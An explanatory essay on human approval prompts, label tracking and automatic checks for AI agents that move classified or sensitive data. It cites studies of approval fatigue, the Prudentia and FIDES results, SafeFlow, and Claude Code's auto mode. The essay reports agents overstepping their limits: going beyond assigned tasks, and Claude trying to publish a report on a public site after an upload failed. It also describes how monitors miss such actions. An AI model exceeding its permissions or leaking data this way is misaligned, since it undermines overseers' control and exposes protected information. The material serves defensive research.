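When a label check blocks an agent's action, the site can refuse the action or ask a person to approve it. Asking lets the agent complete some tasks that a refusal would stop, but it brings back the confirmation dialog, and the person answering it knows less than an analyst pasting between two windows did.

### The same dialog in a different job

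An analyst who pastes a paragraph between two windows has chosen the transfer herself and has probably read the text. An agent's user sets a task, but the agent chooses the steps, and the user may never have opened the documents it read. Since she did not choose the transfer, she can only judge whether it seems to fit the task.

Human approval is a weak test of whether an agent should move data between labels. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task but looked related to it. Of the 34 participants who had to approve or deny each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not call for, and 12 let it read private messages.

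Agents' approval prompts often include little information about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, attributes 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. A prompt may show only the command "python3 setup.py", and a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

How often analysts saw the Selection Manager's dialog is unknown, but most dialogs would have followed a paste they made by hand. For agents, figures for Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A separate Anthropic analysis of about 235,000 people found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. At that rate,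 50 prompts a day would be about 12 an hour, and 200 a day would be 50 an hour. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, so 50 prompts an hour would take nearly seven minutes of every hour.

| | Paste between windows | Prompt from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the transfer | the user, by highlighting and pasting | the agent, while carrying out the user's task |
| Requests in an hour | not recorded; about one for each paste between labels | perhaps 10 to 50 for a programmer who approves each one |
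| Whether the person knows the source text | usually, because she has just highlighted it | often not |
| What the prompt shows | both labels, both owners and the text | usually a command or a tool call |

### Counting the approvals that a label-tracking agent needs

An agent that tracks labels can ask for human approval less often, because it needs approval only when an action would break the label policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier tests missed this benefit. Those tests compared a secured agent that never asked for approval with an unsecured agent, as though the unsecured one needed no supervision. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user to approve every action that changes something or sends data out.

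Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. Let v be the number of tool calls in one run that break the policy and therefore need approval:

- The human load is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k. TCR@0 therefore counts only the tasks that it completes without any approval.

They define autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions that need no approval. Neither measure is that fraction, but their results allow an estimate of it. They ran a basic agent that asks for approval of every consequential call, and the same agent with labels added. Both completed the same share of tasks, and the labels removed between 22 and 34 percent of the approvals, depending on the model.

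Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on the floating-label system FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without reading. If the model opens a variable, its context becomes untrusted, and every consequential call after that needs approval. Prudentia adds three things:

1. The planning model knows the label of its context and the policy for each tool.
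2. Before it opens a variable, it must write down why it needs to and which calls will follow.
3. When it opens the variable, it can ask the user to endorse the text, which means declaring it trustworthy.

Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one prompt; otherwise, she has to approve each call. If the agent only needs to show her what the email contains, it opens the variable without asking, because no consequential call will follow.

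The table shows the results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. Each cell gives the human load, then TCR@0.

| Model | Asks about every consequential call | Labels only | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4; 28.0% | 39.4; 38.4% | 7.8; 50.3% | 23.8; 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2; 24.3% | 32.4; 35.5% | 18.8; 50.1% | 16.4; 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6; 32.8% | 34.6; 42.5% | 36.8; 53.2% | 19.2; 59.4% |
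| GPT-5 | 52.0; 35.1% | 40.4; 43.4% | 41.3; 57.1% | 7.3; 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth of the approvals that FIDES needed, and it finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks without any. With GPT-4o it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES, although Kolluri and colleagues write that Prudentia consistently reduces the approval load. Some of that difference is because FIDES finished fewer tasks with GPT-4o. Prudentia seems to depend on a model that plans well. With GPT-4o, each task also cost about 4 to 10 times as much as with labels alone.

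A real user would see more prompts than these figures suggest, because the figures exclude failed tasks, in which the agents often retried actions that broke the policy. No one answered the prompts; Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the calls in every successful run and stop any that came from an attack.

Prudentia mainly defends against hostile instructions and does less to keep secrets from moving to lower labels. The secrecy counterpart of endorsement would lower the label of some text once, for the rest of the task. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user has to approve individual calls.

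Their policy also lets an agent send data without a prompt if every recipient may read it, or if only trusted text influenced the decision to send it. Under the second condition, an agent that has read a SECRET B report by a trusted author could send it to a CONFIDENTIAL address without asking. This is reasonable if the user asked for the message and has the right to release the report. A classified site would call it an unconfirmed downgrade and would have to check the recipients every time, so the human load there would probably be higher than in the table.

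### What approval rates leave out

Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Neither source gives a sample size.

A high approval rate does not show whether people decide well. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 percent. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97 percent, but on average catches only about one of the bad ones. A researcher has to know which prompts were bad to tell the two reviewers apart.

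Anthropic tested human approval by paying 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may also occur because the people who reach 50 prompts are the ones who click fastest.

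The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful, although they did not know what the evaluation measured. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

People describe themselves as more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

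None of these studies tested whether people could tell if text was safe to move to a lower label. Judging this is probably harder than recognizing a dangerous command, because the text alone may not show how sensitive it is. But an analyst who could go to prison for a leak may read more carefully than a paid tester.

### Standing permission on the workstation and in agent software

Both kinds of system let people avoid the dialog. The nearest equivalents in Trusted Solaris and Claude Code are:

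| Trusted Solaris | Claude Code |
|---|---|
| automatic reply to listed types of request, such as the length of a selection | a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches |
| a privilege that lets one program bypass the Selection Manager | an allow-rule for one program, such as any Python command |
| an authorization that lets one user skip the dialog | a bypass mode, which turns off the prompts |
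| a system-wide setting that confirms one kind of transfer | an organization-wide default mode |

The workstation's exemption was narrower than the bypass mode because the user still needed authorization for the transfer itself, and only an administrator could grant it. Claude Code users can usually set their own exemptions unless their organization has restricted them.

Many users have turned off at least some approval prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

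Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 it became the default for individual and small-team plans. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the check. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

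Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

One action that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic amounted to a downgrade. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. No attacker was involved, and Claude was only trying to finish its task. Auto mode now always refuses to send secrets outside, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. TX's ban on pasting downward likewise left the user free to retype the text.

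The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the contents of the files that the agent read. Anthropic withholds the contents so that hostile text in them cannot influence the check, so the model often cannot determine where a piece of text came from. If an agent puts one sentence from a SECRET B report into a message, the model may have no evidence that the sentence is secret, whereas a floating label would still cover it.

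### Whether repeated prompts lead to standing permission

One prediction is that if a system often asks about harmless actions, people will stop reading the prompts and then find a way to avoid seeing them. The data on Claude Code fit this. In an Anthropic study of interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same figure. Blockchain News, a weaker source, reported over 40 percent for users who had reached 750 sessions.

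Some users describe the same process. A third of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved automatic approval, which users had accepted to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Fatigue is only one possible cause. Anthropic notes that some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it, since Claude Code used to ask about each action by default. Users may also have learned from experience that the agent is reliable. People who find the agent unreliable may give up before their 750th session, which would raise the rate among those who remain.

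Experienced users still supervised the agent. According to Blockchain News, they interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching and intervening. That can work for programming, where developers can often restore an earlier version of the code, but it works badly for releasing secrets, because a disclosure can't be undone.

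Yan's experiment seems to contradict the prediction, but its sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short for anyone to tire of prompts. One group of 35 participants could set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, ask each time, or never allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The participants had no earlier experience with the assistant, and newcomers who want to be asked at first may change their minds after a month.

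So the evidence supports the prediction for programmers who control their own settings, but it does not show how much of the change is due to fatigue. When an administrator controls the settings, as on the workstations, a tired user can only click OK faster or ask for an exemption.

### The case for better prompts and fewer of them

Defenders of human approval can argue that the problem is too many prompts about trivial actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of whole plans presented for approval and 3 percent of requests for single actions, so they evidently read some requests closely. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, and the 39 percent therefore does not measure how many dangerous plans they would catch.

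Reducing the number of prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. For a second group of 44 people, a model allowed eight harmless actions, so they decided only on the other ten, seven of which went beyond the task. The first group decided on all 18. If harmless prompts were dulling people's attention, the second group should have refused more of those seven than the first group did.

| Group | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked |
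|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model removed harmless prompts | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set their own rules first | 10.9 | 67% |

The third figure is hard to interpret because these participants saw prompts only for the kinds of action they chose to be asked about. Yan also recruited extra people for this group after random assignment ended. Still, the group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer out-of-task actions overall than the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting the rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. The main argument for fewer prompts is that they would help over a whole working day, which the short session could not test.

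Another way to reduce prompts is to reuse an approval within narrow limits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, which, as Yan describes it, sets those limits on the tool and its arguments. Applied to labels, an analyst could approve moving one report from SECRET B to SECRET for three named readers. The downgrade authorization in Trusted Extensions had no such limits.

Software could also learn to answer approval requests for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide on agents' requests for data, to automate those decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference, and a system trained on tired users' answers would learn to approve nearly everything.

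A transfer needs no human approval if everyone who can read the destination may also read the sources, because nothing moves to a lower label. For riskier transfers, *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding back actions such as sending data outside until fixed rules have checked the whole chain of steps. The rules generally release an action only if the task needs it and its target is authorized, and they block any chain that carries protected data outside. In tests on four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 69.3 to 12.7 percent, but the system also blocked 5 to 7 percent of harmless tasks. One successful attack in eight may be a good result for an office assistant, but it is far too many for a system that releases SECRET text. The method also depends on language models to identify the sensitive data before the rules can apply.

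For the downgrades that remain, Kolluri and colleagues suggest prompts that show the labels and origin of the data, which an attacker cannot alter, but they leave the design to future work. Such a prompt could tell an analyst that a summary is SECRET B because the agent opened one particular report, so she would know which document to compare it with. The prompt would help less as the agent read more, because after seven documents it might have to list all seven.

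The best time to ask for the user's approval may be before the agent opens a document. Nearly all respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, because reading seems harmless. But with a floating label, a single read can block much of the agent's later work. A prompt before the read could have the user decide whether the task needs the file, which she can judge without checking any text for secrets. Researchers could test these prompts as Anthropic tested its own, by planting a request that should be refused and counting how many people refuse it.
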